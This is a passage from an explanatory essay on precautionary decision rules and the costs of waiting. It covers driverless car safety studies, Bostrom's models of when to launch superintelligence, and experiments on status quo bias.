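Maximin favours doing nothing, because the worst outcome is then −12, compared with −17 for the treatment. The *minimax regret* rule, which picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, favours the treatment. Hansson considers doing nothing the precautionary choice, since treatment could lead to the worst outcome of all. But people who can say whether the first group's chance of being right is nearer to 10% or 80% don't need either rule. The treatment gains 7 if that group is right and loses 5 otherwise, so it has the better average whenever the chance is more than 5 in 12, or about 42%.

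*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle captures our intuitions about the core cases, and argues that a handful of different precautionary practices, drawn from navigation, capture them better. Gardiner's conditions are still a useful checklist, because a cautious regulator who applies them has to explain why the guaranteed minimum is good enough and for whom.

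### When the first error is final

The most serious limit on trial and error is that people can learn from an error only if someone survives it. Wildavsky had recognized this before he wrote his letter. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) describe a situation in which the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause catastrophe. They write that people would then need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from, not just react to the others.

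Small chances of an unrecoverable disaster also add up over repeated trials. If each trial has an independent 1% chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving 100 trials is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A run of successes helps only if people learn from it how to make the next trial safer. Wildavsky's remark that the second generation needs a first to learn from has little force for such hazards, because the first may leave nobody to learn from it.

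This is a strong reason to refuse some new things, but the status quo may contain final errors of its own. Suppose a technology has a 1% chance of destroying a community and would remove a 3% chance that something else destroys it. A community that cared only about its survival should adopt the technology. The catastrophe argument therefore favours the status quo only when the change would raise the total chance of a final error. (The next section takes up models in which people also face a yearly chance of death while they wait.)

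The argument also needs a standard of credibility like Gardiner's fourth condition. Anyone can imagine how a precaution might lead to catastrophe, and if every such story counted, Sunstein's paralysis would return. Even when a catastrophe is credible, if no ordinary good could ever outweigh the risk of it, people would have to give up almost everything for a tiny reduction in that risk. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves impossibility results for two plausible versions of the principle, which illustrate how hard it is to make the principle consistent with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

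### Treating an unknown danger as no danger

Someone without a reliable probability can also err in the other direction, by concluding that because nobody can predict how a situation will go, it will be fine. Scott Alexander calls this the "safe uncertainty fallacy" in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, his reply to a piece by the economist Tyler Cowen on the fear that artificial intelligence might destroy humanity. Cowen argued that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do, that people were right to go ahead with fire, and that extinction is a "distant possibility" like every other imaginable future.

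Alexander asks readers to suppose astronomers have spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, and their uncertainty would not be reassuring. He then looks for a better version of Cowen's argument and rejects the three he finds.

No invention has yet killed everyone, but that doesn't show that new ones are safe. One could as well compare AI to the more intelligent human species that, according to Alexander, each wiped out their predecessors, and nothing in Cowen's argument shows which comparison is right. Counting extinction as one of a hundred possible outcomes doesn't give it a probability of 1%, because the outcomes are not equally likely and anyone could lower the figure by thinking up more of them. A danger that nobody has proven may also still be real. Alexander recalls doctors who dismissed the idea that the new coronavirus could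 spread between humans because they found no evidence for it, even though nobody had yet done a study.

Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't make a danger small, but it doesn't make it large either. He advises giving a probability of 50% to a statement one knows nothing about. This applies the Principle of Insufficient Reason, the principle of treating possibilities as equally likely when one knows nothing about their probabilities, which Sunstein calls essentially arbitrary. The result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. "Extinction or not" gives extinction a probability of 50%, while a list of a hundred outcomes gives it 1%. Alexander found the same problem in Cowen's argument. He said his own estimate of 33% for AI came from long thought about the question, so it needs to be defended on its merits.

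People can mistake a lack of proof of harm for a sign of safety as easily with old things as with new ones. Some regulators made this mistake about asbestos when it was already widely used.

### Doing harm, allowing harm and consent

Many people believe that it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save someone. If they are right, the status quo may deserve special standing, because a regulator who approves the drug contributes to the 5 deaths from side effects, while one who refuses it only allows the deaths from the disease. The distinction would also answer Sunstein. If precaution forbade doing harm but not allowing it, doing nothing would always be permitted.

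Whether the regulator should approve the drug depends on how much worse it is to cause a death than to allow one. The drug causes 5 deaths and prevents 20, so the regulator should refuse it only if causing a death is more than four times as bad as allowing one. Someone who thinks it is twice as bad should still approve the drug. Someone who thinks that no number of lives saved ever justifies causing a death must reject any medicine that occasionally kills a patient.

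It is also unclear which option does the harm. A regulator who approves a drug gives it to nobody. It lets a company sell the drug to patients who want it. A regulator who refuses the drug forbids the sale and punishes anyone who disobeys, and this looks more like an act than an omission. In the river town, if the town itself runs the ferry, it causes the 8 ferry deaths as surely as it would cause the 2 on the bridge. The comparison is then between 8w and 2w, and w makes no difference. The distinction helps the status quo mainly where its harm comes from nature or from other people. (A later section describes experiments on whether people prefer inaction for its own sake, along with the reversal test, a check for bias towards the current option.)

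A separate reason for caution is that the people exposed to a risk may not have consented to it. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argues that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we do not know, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Her example is a carpool driver who finds that the back seatbelts are broken. He needs his passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to make them late by fixing the belts, even if they would all have preferred to take the risk.

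Buchak represents caution by giving bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would. For an option with two outcomes, where p is the probability of the better one, its value is

value = worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

If r(p) = p, this is the ordinary average. For a cautious person, r(p) is less than p, such as p to the power of 2.5. Buchak applies the method to a simple climate policy example, with made-up values for how well future people fare. Without limits on emissions, there is a 5% chance of a disaster worth −10,000 and a 95% chance of an outcome worth 500. Limits cut the chance of disaster to 1%, but the other outcome is then worth 0.

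| Policy | Ordinary average | Value for the cautious person |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited emissions | −25 | about −764 |
| Limits on emissions | −100 | about −248 |

Someone who goes by averages would leave emissions unlimited, while a cautious person would limit them. Buchak thinks we should assume future people are cautious, since we cannot ask them. She rejects maximin as unreasonable because it gives no weight to the chance of a good outcome. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) likewise argues that this kind of risk avoidance supports the precautionary principle better than a dislike of unknown probabilities does.

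Buchak's argument supports protecting people from bad outcomes, whether these come from a new option or an old one. In her climate example, it supports giving up people's existing freedom to emit. It also doesn't change the earlier result about the drug. Even a very cautious patient should take the drug, because r rises with her chance of survival.

Buchak acknowledges a weakness in her argument. She cannot explain why people may complain that we took too much risk for them but not that we took too little. Her carpool example is persuasive because arriving late is nearly harmless. If a passenger were on the way to hospital with a heart attack, the driver could hardly call the repair a blameless choice. Patients who die untreated after a regulator refuses a drug did not consent to the refusal either.

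### The value of waiting for information

A regulator can often postpone the choice and learn more. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when an action is irreversible, this flexibility has a value of its own, called *option value*. Even someone who isn't averse to risk should place some extra value on an option that can still be changed later.

Suppose a new technology has an equal chance of turning out to be worth +100 or −80, and nobody can undo it once it is in use. Acting now is worth

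0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−80) = 10

on average. Suppose that a year's wait would reveal which it is. If the news is good, people go ahead and get 100. If it is bad, they drop the idea and get 0. Before counting the harm of the wait itself, waiting is therefore worth

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50

Waiting is worth 50 − h, where h is the harm from the status quo that the technology would have prevented during that year. Waiting is better than acting now only if h is below 40.

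The 40 depends on the assumptions, and small changes to them can remove most of it:

| Assumption | Value of acting now | Value of waiting, before its harm | Waiting wins if its harm is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| The year reveals everything | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| The year's evidence is right 80% of the time | 10 | 32 | 22 |
| The year reveals everything, but people who act now can reverse a bad result and lose only 20 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
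| The year reveals nothing | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A delay that reveals nothing cannot justify any harm it causes, so people who ask for one should be able to say what they expect to learn. Wildavsky stressed that sometimes people can learn only by trying, and in those cases a small trial may be best. Suppose a technology is equally likely to be good or bad, and full use gains 100 if it is good. If a trial at a tenth of full scale loses 8 when the technology is bad, and reveals enough for people to go ahead in full when it is good, the trial is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 8, or 46, before subtracting the harm of the wait. That is close to the 50 that learning for free would be worth. A small trial does not help if the technology's first error would leave no chance to recover, even at a small scale.

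The status quo can also cause irreversible harm. A patient can die waiting for a new drug as well as from taking it, and existing pollution can drive a species extinct. US government guidance in force until 2023 allowed regulators to defer a decision for lack of data, but warned that "Delaying a decision will also have costs". Sunstein points out that agencies will seldom be able to calculate those costs, because they lack the same information they are waiting for. They can usually count the deaths that the status quo causes in a year, but may not yet know how many the new option would have prevented.

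## Models of how long to wait for a safer option

Waiting can give engineers time to make a new option safer, as well as reveal how dangerous it is. The best time to go ahead then depends on how fast they improve it and how many people die in the meantime. Researchers have modelled this trade-off for driverless cars, where each crash harms a few people, and for advanced artificial intelligence, where some fear that one failure could kill everyone.

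### Driverless cars that are only slightly safer than people

More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. Companies were already testing driverless cars, but some people opposed selling them until they were nearly perfect. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a report from the American research organization RAND, estimated the harm that policy would do. It compared selling the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

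Their model adds up road deaths over the following decades. According to its documentation, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017), the things it varies include how widely people adopt the cars, whether the cars make people travel more, how safe they are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade them. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios that the researchers examined:

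| | Sell early | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% safer than human drivers | nearly perfect |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the first scenario, the cars keep improving and are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035, five years before they go on sale in the second scenario. Across all the conditions in *The Enemy of Good*, waiting never led to fewer deaths in the long term. The totals were similar in some conditions, but in the worst case waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

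Very little of this benefit comes from the first cars. If cars that are 10% safer drove a tenth of all miles, they would save about 370 of the 37,000 lives lost each year. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* therefore puts the advantage of selling early at thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

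The large later gains depend on the assumption that the software improves mainly from driving on new roads and in new conditions, so cars that millions of people use should improve faster than a small test fleet. If developers could improve the cars just as quickly in simulators, waiting would lead to fewer additional deaths.

Waiting would probably still lead to some additional deaths, because even the early policy admits only cars that are safer than the average driver. In the model, waiting could save lives only indirectly, for example if early cars greatly increased traffic, or if safer cars attracted customers fast enough to make up for the lost years. The researchers varied both effects, and neither was large enough. Since no policy in the model admits cars more dangerous than the average driver, the result doesn't support selling such cars in the hope that they will improve.

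The model also leaves out public anger. Kalra warned that a backlash over one crash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life, so she thought the right threshold was probably between just better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband was president of a company developing driverless vehicles, and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the peer-reviewed report.

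### What driverless fleets have done since

Driverless cars reached the public in 2020 as a taxi service run by Waymo in Phoenix, Arizona, rather than as cars people could buy. There was also a backlash. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, describe two crashes that damaged public confidence and shut down the programmes responsible. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and later a Cruise vehicle dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. But Waymo continued to expand, so the backlash did not stop the industry as a whole.

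The same study, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, independently compares driverless cars with human drivers. The comparison is difficult mainly because companies had to report even scrapes, while people leave more than half of their crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the companies' description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They found 64 such crashes, including doubtful cases, in about 50 million driverless miles by Waymo's cars between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%).

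Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower than that of human drivers, partly because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty. In Austin, Texas, Waymo's overall crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but this is based on only two crashes. None of the 64 crashes was fatal. Human drivers would be expected to have about one fatal crash over the same distance, so Waymo's record is weak evidence about its risk of deaths, the outcome counted in the RAND model.

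Waymo reports that over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injury or death. The company adjusts the human figures for unreported injuries and for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars travel only on urban roads that have been mapped in advance. Other companies publish too little about their mileage to allow the same comparison.

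Waymo's cars are well past the 10% threshold, and on injuries they may be past the 75% one. If those gains extend to deaths, refusing to allow such cars until they are nearly perfect would lead to more deaths. But no country tried either of the policies that Kalra and Groves compared. Waymo began with a small service in chosen areas and expanded it gradually, so its record cannot show how many people an earlier mass release would have saved or killed.

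Teoh and colleagues point out that the baseline of average human driving includes drunk and distracted drivers, so driverless cars are being compared with how people actually drive rather than how well people could drive. Robotaxis could also add traffic, which would offset some of the benefit of fewer crashes per mile.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Crashes let engineers learn from errors that most people survive. Some opponents of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) think it would allow no such learning, and compare building it to Russian roulette. The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejects the comparison in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) because someone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe, whereas about 170,000 people already die every day.

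Bostrom thinks people alive today are more like a patient with severe heart disease. Without a bypass operation, she has a small chance of dying each day, and those chances add up. The operation might kill her at once, but if it succeeds she could live many more years. If she waits for a better surgeon, she might die before one appears.

He first considers a choice between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one, and counts only the interests of people who already exist. If a person's yearly probability of death is a constant m, she can expect to live another 1/m years. Let q be the quality of each year, and let 0 stand for life before a successful launch and 1 for life after it. Never launching is then worth q0/m0. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, launching is worth (1 − x) × q1/m1. Launching is better when

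(1 − x) × q1/m1 > q0/m0

which rearranges to

x < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0)

Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, and that a successful launch would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, giving them about 1,400 years. If quality of life stayed the same, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

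| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 99% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33% | 67% | 93% |

So the 97% depends heavily on the belief that a superintelligence would stop people ageing. Bostrom thinks it could greatly speed up medical research, which is plausible, but nobody has evidence about how long people would then live. Still, even the 33%, which follows from a modest gain in lifespan, is far above the risk most people would accept from a new technology.

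### When more time makes the launch safer

Never launching and launching today are not the only options. In Bostrom's next model, safety research reduces the risk of a catastrophic launch over time. If the risk today is p0 and it falls at a yearly rate r, the risk after t years is

p(t) = p0 × exp(−r × t)

A person's expected remaining life, if the launch happens at time t, is

E(t) = (1 − exp(−m0 × t))/m0 + exp(−m0 × t) × (1 − p(t))/m1

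The first part is the life she can expect before the launch. The second is her chance of living until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the life she would then gain. Setting the derivative of E to zero shows that the best moment comes when the launch risk has fallen to

p* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

If the risk is already below p*, waiting any longer shortens her expected life. With 40 and 1,400 remaining years, the formula gives these waits:

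| Launch risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress tend to favour an early launch. When progress is very slow, people gain little by waiting, and when it is very fast, a short wait gives them most of the benefit. Long waits make sense only when the initial risk is high and progress is fairly slow.

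A launch can still be dangerous when the best wait in this table is short. If the risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is in 9.4 years. By then about a fifth of the people alive today have died, and those who remain face a 19% chance that the launch kills them.

Bostrom then changes how people value their years. One change is discounting, which gives later years less weight because they are later. Another makes life after the launch better than life now. He also allows for diminishing returns, since few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. His main version values a total of x discounted years in proportion to x to the power of 0.74, a curve within the range that health economists have estimated. His formulas give these results when the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year:

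| Assumptions, each added to those above | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Years count 3% less for each year of delay | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Diminishing returns to extra life | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting delays the launch when the main benefit is centuries of extra life, because most of those centuries lie far in the future. But if life after the launch is also much better, an impatient person wants it to start sooner. With life twice as good, the 3% discount shortens the wait from 9.2 years to 6.7. Improvements in quality have a limited effect on the wait, because once the benefit is large enough, almost all that matters is living to receive it.

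Diminishing returns favour a later launch because the launch is the larger gamble. Bostrom's curve would lower the 97% bound only to about 93%. But that curve comes from studies of ordinary lifespans, and people might feel very differently about a life of 1,400 years.

He also expects safety research to be most productive just after someone builds a system capable of becoming a superintelligence, because researchers can then test the system itself and use its abilities in their work, instead of studying only its weaker predecessors. He expects rapid progress for some months and then diminishing returns. In many of the cases he works through, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before wide use.

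In a further version, developers test the system as they improve it, and each test is more likely to fail when the risk is high. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than to set a fixed date. The tests help only if developers are willing to act on a failed one.

The models show what follows from their assumptions, but the values of p0 and r have to come from elsewhere. Waymo's crash rate comes from counting crashes over millions of miles. Nobody can estimate p0 and r by counting catastrophic launches, so they are guesses, and a small change in r can change the best wait by years.

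### Which hazard people face while they wait

The most important number in these models may be the *background hazard*, the yearly probability of harm while people wait. Bostrom uses 2.5%, an average person's yearly chance of dying. That is the right figure if the goal is to maximize the chance that people alive today live to see a successful launch. If the goal is for humanity to survive, the relevant hazard is the yearly chance that something other than the launch destroys civilization, which is presumably much lower.

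A simple calculation, which is not Bostrom's own, shows how much this matters. Suppose only survival counts, both up to the launch and through it. With a background hazard m, the chance of surviving both is

S(t) = exp(−m × t) × (1 − p(t))

A little more waiting reduces the launch risk by r × p a year but costs m × (1 − p) through background deaths. The best moment comes when the two are equal, which is when

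p = m/(m + r)

Now suppose the launch risk is 20% today and r is 0.105, which means the risk falls by about 10% a year:

| Background hazard | Best wait | Risk at launch | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% a year (individual death) | 4.5 months | 19% | 80% |
| 1% a year | 8 years | 9% | 84% |
| 0.1% a year (collapse of civilization) | 29 years | 1% | 96% |

The 0.1% is only illustrative. But two people who agree about the AI and the speed of safety research could still disagree by almost three decades on how long to wait, just because one counts individual deaths and the other the end of civilization.

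Each would consider the other's plan reckless. After a 29-year wait, an average person alive today would have only a 48% chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, compared with 80% if the launch happened now. A launch after four and a half months would give civilization an 81% chance of survival instead of the 96% it could have had. Someone who gives equal weight to the person's and civilization's chances of survival would wait a little over six years.

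The surgery comparison fits only one side of this disagreement. Each living person is like a patient with a fatal condition, but humanity is like a healthy patient with a small yearly risk of accident, who would do better to wait if a dangerous operation will soon be safer. On either view, waiting has value only if the launch risk will fall or is so high that people would rather never launch.

Binder's earlier *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), as Bostrom summarizes it, weighs the risk that accumulates while people wait against the one-off risk of the launch. In this model, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. If safety means the chance 1 − p that the launch succeeds, and p falls at a steady rate, this condition leads to the formula above. Bostrom's appendix derives the same threshold for the limiting case in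 which life after the launch is so good that only reaching it matters.

In Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), a planner instead decides how long to run AI that makes the economy grow faster but carries the same risk of extinction every year. Bostrom reports that the answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra wealth falls as people get richer.

As a simplified example, suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year with a 1% yearly chance of extinction, and people can stop it at any time and keep what they have gained. At the start, they value a year of life at six times a year's consumption, and this multiple rises as they get richer. Another year of AI is worth the risk until the multiple reaches ten, when the 1% chance of extinction cancels out the benefit of 10% growth.

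If every doubling of consumption is equally valuable, people reach that point after 40 years, having accepted a 33% chance of extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls faster, so that utility is 7 − 1/c when consumption is c times its starting level, they reach it after about four and a half years, having accepted a 4% chance.

The tolerable risk is much higher in Jones's model if AI also reduces mortality, because additional years of life keep their value as people grow richer, while additional goods do not. This agrees with Bostrom's result that most of the case for accepting a high risk comes from longer life.

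### What the calculation leaves out

The 97% figure is the risk below which a launch would raise life expectancy under the assumptions of Bostrom's simplest model. He does not recommend accepting a risk that high, and he says that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. But his abstract states that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", so readers can reasonably take the models as an argument for speed. The strength of that argument depends on how well the models' omissions can be justified.

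Bostrom's largest omission is future generations, which he leaves for later work. He acknowledges that extinction becomes a central concern once they are counted, and that his own 2003 paper showed that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

The go/no-go condition leaves out humanity's future, as a comparison of two launches shows. In the first, there is a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. In the second, a randomly chosen 97% of people certainly die and the rest live for 1,400 years. Every person has the same prospects in both, so the condition gives the same answer for both. Anyone who cares at all about humanity's future should consider the first launch worse, even though most people would be appalled by the second, because the second leaves about 240 million people who can have children.

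A defender of the calculation could reply that killing people by lottery is morally different from allowing a risky technology, or that the second launch leaves some people with far longer lives than others. These are good reasons to reject the second launch, but a defender who gives either one concedes that expected years of life are not all that matters in such a choice.

People alive today also want things for others. Bostrom thinks the wish to protect relatives roughly cancels out, since grandparents might prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and the young might prefer an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. But the wish for humanity to continue doesn't cancel out. Someone who would give up years of her own life to make extinction less likely would be acting on her own preferences, yet her choice would be a mistake under the model.

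The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A heart patient accepts a risk for herself, while a company or government that launched a superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone, including people who had refused it. People who die because a launch comes late may not have consented to the delay either, like patients who die after a regulator refuses a drug. Consent therefore doesn't settle when to launch, but it gives people a claim to take part in the decision.

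People with different life expectancies would choose different launch dates. If the launch risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait under Bostrom's formula is about four months for someone with 10 years left to live and almost 13 years for someone with 60 years left. The old, the sick and the poor generally have more reason to want an early launch. Bostrom argues that if society gives extra weight to the worst off, it should therefore launch sooner than an average person would prefer.

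That conclusion depends on who counts as badly off. If dying before 70 is a serious misfortune and living far beyond it adds little, the young have the most to lose, and the best date moves later. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks illness and loss are the main reasons people find old age unappealing, and a successful superintelligence could remove them. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

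Ordinary medical research may also lengthen lives, which would justify a longer wait for superintelligence. If it halved mortality straight away, the best wait in the same 50% case would rise from 9.4 years to about 15. Bostrom notes that even expecting such progress would justify waiting longer. In his example, people become confident that medicine will reduce age-related decline by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years for a safer launch and lose less than they would by waiting 10 years today. But he treats such breakthroughs as variations on his main models and does not include their probability in those models. Someone who thinks a breakthrough is likely in the next few decades should therefore regard his shorter waits as too short.

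The models also count a failed launch as immediate death and nothing worse. If failure could leave people in lasting misery, the acceptable risk would fall. If failure brought suffering as bad as 1,400 years of life would be good, launching would be worth 1,400 × (1 − x) − 1,400 × x. This would exceed the 40 years of not launching only if the risk x were below about 49%. But Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with ours, might not kill everyone. In that case, the acceptable risk of misalignment would be higher than the acceptable risk of extinction.

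### How much a pause must achieve

Whether a pause is worthwhile can depend more on how much it lowers the risk than on how high the risk is to begin with. A 20% launch risk may be a good reason to wait if a year's work would halve it, while a 50% risk is no reason to wait if nothing will reduce it and people would rather launch than do without.

The survival formula from the previous calculation shows how much a pause would have to achieve. With a launch risk of 20% today, these are the highest risks that could remain after the pause without leaving people worse off:

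| Background hazard | After a one-year pause | After a five-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% a year (individual death) | 18.0% | 9.3% |
| 0.1% a year (collapse of civilization) | 19.9% | 19.6% |

Someone who counts individual deaths should support a five-year pause only if it would more than halve the risk, but someone concerned with the survival of civilization could support a pause that reduced the risk by half a percentage point, as long as the pause caused no harm itself.

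Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause in AI development could do harm in several ways. If it came too early and seemed pointless, people might be less willing to pause again when a pause would help most. It might drive the work into secret programmes, or into military ones if the rules exempted national security. Computer hardware could keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advanced abruptly once the pause ended. Enforcing the pause might also require extensive surveillance and control.

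A temporary pause could also become permanent. If the people in charge were always healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, they might postpone the launch each time the date arrived.

He calls these effects plausible but does not estimate how likely they are, so it does not follow that a pause would do more harm than good. He also mentions possible benefits, such as more money for safety research even if the call for a pause fails. Someone deciding on a pause would have to estimate the harms and benefits of the particular pause design.

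Some pause designs avoid more of the dangers than others. A developer ahead of its competitors could use its lead to take extra precautions. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up, but he thinks any current lead is only a few months. (A later section covers pauses that AI developers have made.) A government moratorium could last longer but would be more likely to outlive its purpose. An international ban might leave development to the least cooperative states if enforcement were weak, or leave nowhere for it to resume if enforcement were strict. A more limited agreement could avoid some of both problems. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China, if they were equally advanced when dangerous systems were close, might suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest computing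 centres were idle.

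## Experiments on how people judge inaction and the status quo

The models of waiting include the deaths that occur before a new option arrives, but people who have to choose may give those deaths much less weight than the deaths the new option would cause. Psychologists and economists have studied such choices since the 1980s, mostly by giving people imaginary decisions and changing one detail.

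Researchers have mainly studied two tendencies. *Status quo bias* is a preference for the current option that its merits do not justify. *Omission bias* is the tendency to judge harm from action as worse than equal or greater harm from inaction. The two usually favour the same choice, because people can often keep things as they are by doing nothing. They favour different choices when things will change unless someone acts. For example, if a flood bank will collapse without repairs, status quo bias favours repairing it, while omission bias favours leaving it alone.

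### Adding a status quo to the same decision

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave a questionnaire to 486 students, most of them in the first year of a business degree. In one problem, students divided a road safety budget between research on safer cars and research on safer highways. Some chose among four splits without being told the current one. Others read that one of the four was the current split. The researchers varied which split was described as current, so they could compare how often students chose a split when it was current, when another was, and when none was identified.

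| Share for cars and for highways | Chosen when it was the current split | Chosen when no split was current | Chosen when another split was current |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 52% | 18% | 16% |
| 60% and 40% | 37% | 21% | 6% |
| 50% and 50% | 32% | 21% | 24% |
| 30% and 70% | 54% | 39% | 28% |

The 70–30 split was the least popular when no split was current, yet about half the students kept it when it was the current one. The groups were small, some with fewer than 20 students, so the individual percentages are rough. But across all the problems, 46 of the 66 options were most popular when they were current and least popular when another option was.

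Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarized the results with two equations. If a share n of people would choose an option when nothing is the status quo, then roughly

share choosing it when it is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83n

share choosing it when something else is = 0.83n

Labeling an option as the status quo makes people more likely to choose it, especially if few would otherwise do so. The share choosing it rises from 10% to about 25% for an unpopular option, from 50% to about 59% for one that half of people would otherwise choose, and by just a few points for one that 80% would otherwise choose. People with a clear preference therefore mostly ignore the label.

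Two other problems measured the size of the effect. Students who played a water commissioner during a drought gave a town an average of 153,000 acre-feet when the previous commissioner had allocated 100,000, and 200,000 when he had allocated 300,000. Their average therefore rose by about a quarter as much as his allocation. Students who played the head of a consulting firm would pay about 10% of the rent to move from an older office to a better one, but wanted a 22% cut to move back. In a problem about leasing aircraft, where students' own earlier choice served as the status quo, the results were mixed, and one version showed a slight effect in the opposite direction.

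Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the problems with American adults recruited online, 311 in a first round and 316 in a second. They registered their plans in advance, which the original researchers had not done, and judged that the original samples were too small for precise estimates. They found the effect in the road safety budget and in the choices between investments and between college jobs. In the budget problem, the odds of choosing a given split were at least about 2.5 times as high when it was the current split as when another split was.

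They found little or no effect in the fourth problem, which was about choosing the colour of a new car. The original evidence was already patchy, since Samuelson and Zeckhauser had found a significant effect only when students had four colours to choose from.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that the car problem differs because the buyer can easily change the colour and knows exactly what he will get. Someone who changes jobs has to move house and may dislike the new colleagues. The job problem did not mention these drawbacks, but people could easily have imagined them. The budget problem gave almost no information about which research would save more lives, so a sensible person might have assumed that the agency had a reason for its current split, as Samuelson and Zeckhauser point out. The replication found its strongest effect in this problem. The experiments show that calling an option the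 status quo changes what people choose, but some of that change may be reasonable.

### Health plans and pensions

Samuelson and Zeckhauser also looked at decisions with real money at stake. In 1986, about 9,200 Harvard employees belonged to one of eight health insurance plans. Blue Cross/Blue Shield had been the dominant plan in 1980, and several new plans had appeared since. Among people aged 42 to 51, 43% of those who had enrolled before 1980 were in the old plan, compared with 23% of new employees. If employees reconsidered their choice every year, the two groups should have chosen much like each other. The gap was similar or proportionally larger in the other age groups. Fewer than 4% of employees changed plans in a year, except in the year when a cheaper version of the old plan appeared. That rate would have had to be more than ten times as high to make the two groups' choices similar.

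Some of the employees had a good reason to stay in the old plan. It let members choose their own doctor, and those who switched to one of the newer plans might lose a doctor they had seen for years. When the cheaper version became available in 1985 with the same choice of doctors, 466 members of the old plan moved to it. That suggests people will leave the status quo when they can keep the part they value, although the familiar name may also have made the new version easier to consider.

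The pension data are weaker evidence of bias. American university teachers could split their retirement contributions between a fund of shares and a fund of bonds and similar assets, and could change the split every year at no cost. Only 28% had ever done so. But new members chose much the same splits as old ones, so there is little sign that the old members would have chosen differently if they had started afresh. The clearest difference was that, among people near retirement, new members put more into the safer fund than old members did.

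Unlike the students, these employees had lived with their choices for years, which is why Samuelson and Zeckhauser expect the bias to be stronger outside the laboratory. People also defend decisions they have already invested in. An investigation of the Teton Dam disaster found that the American agency in charge had never stopped building a dam once it had started, even when safety flaws emerged.

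### Deaths from a vaccine and deaths from a disease

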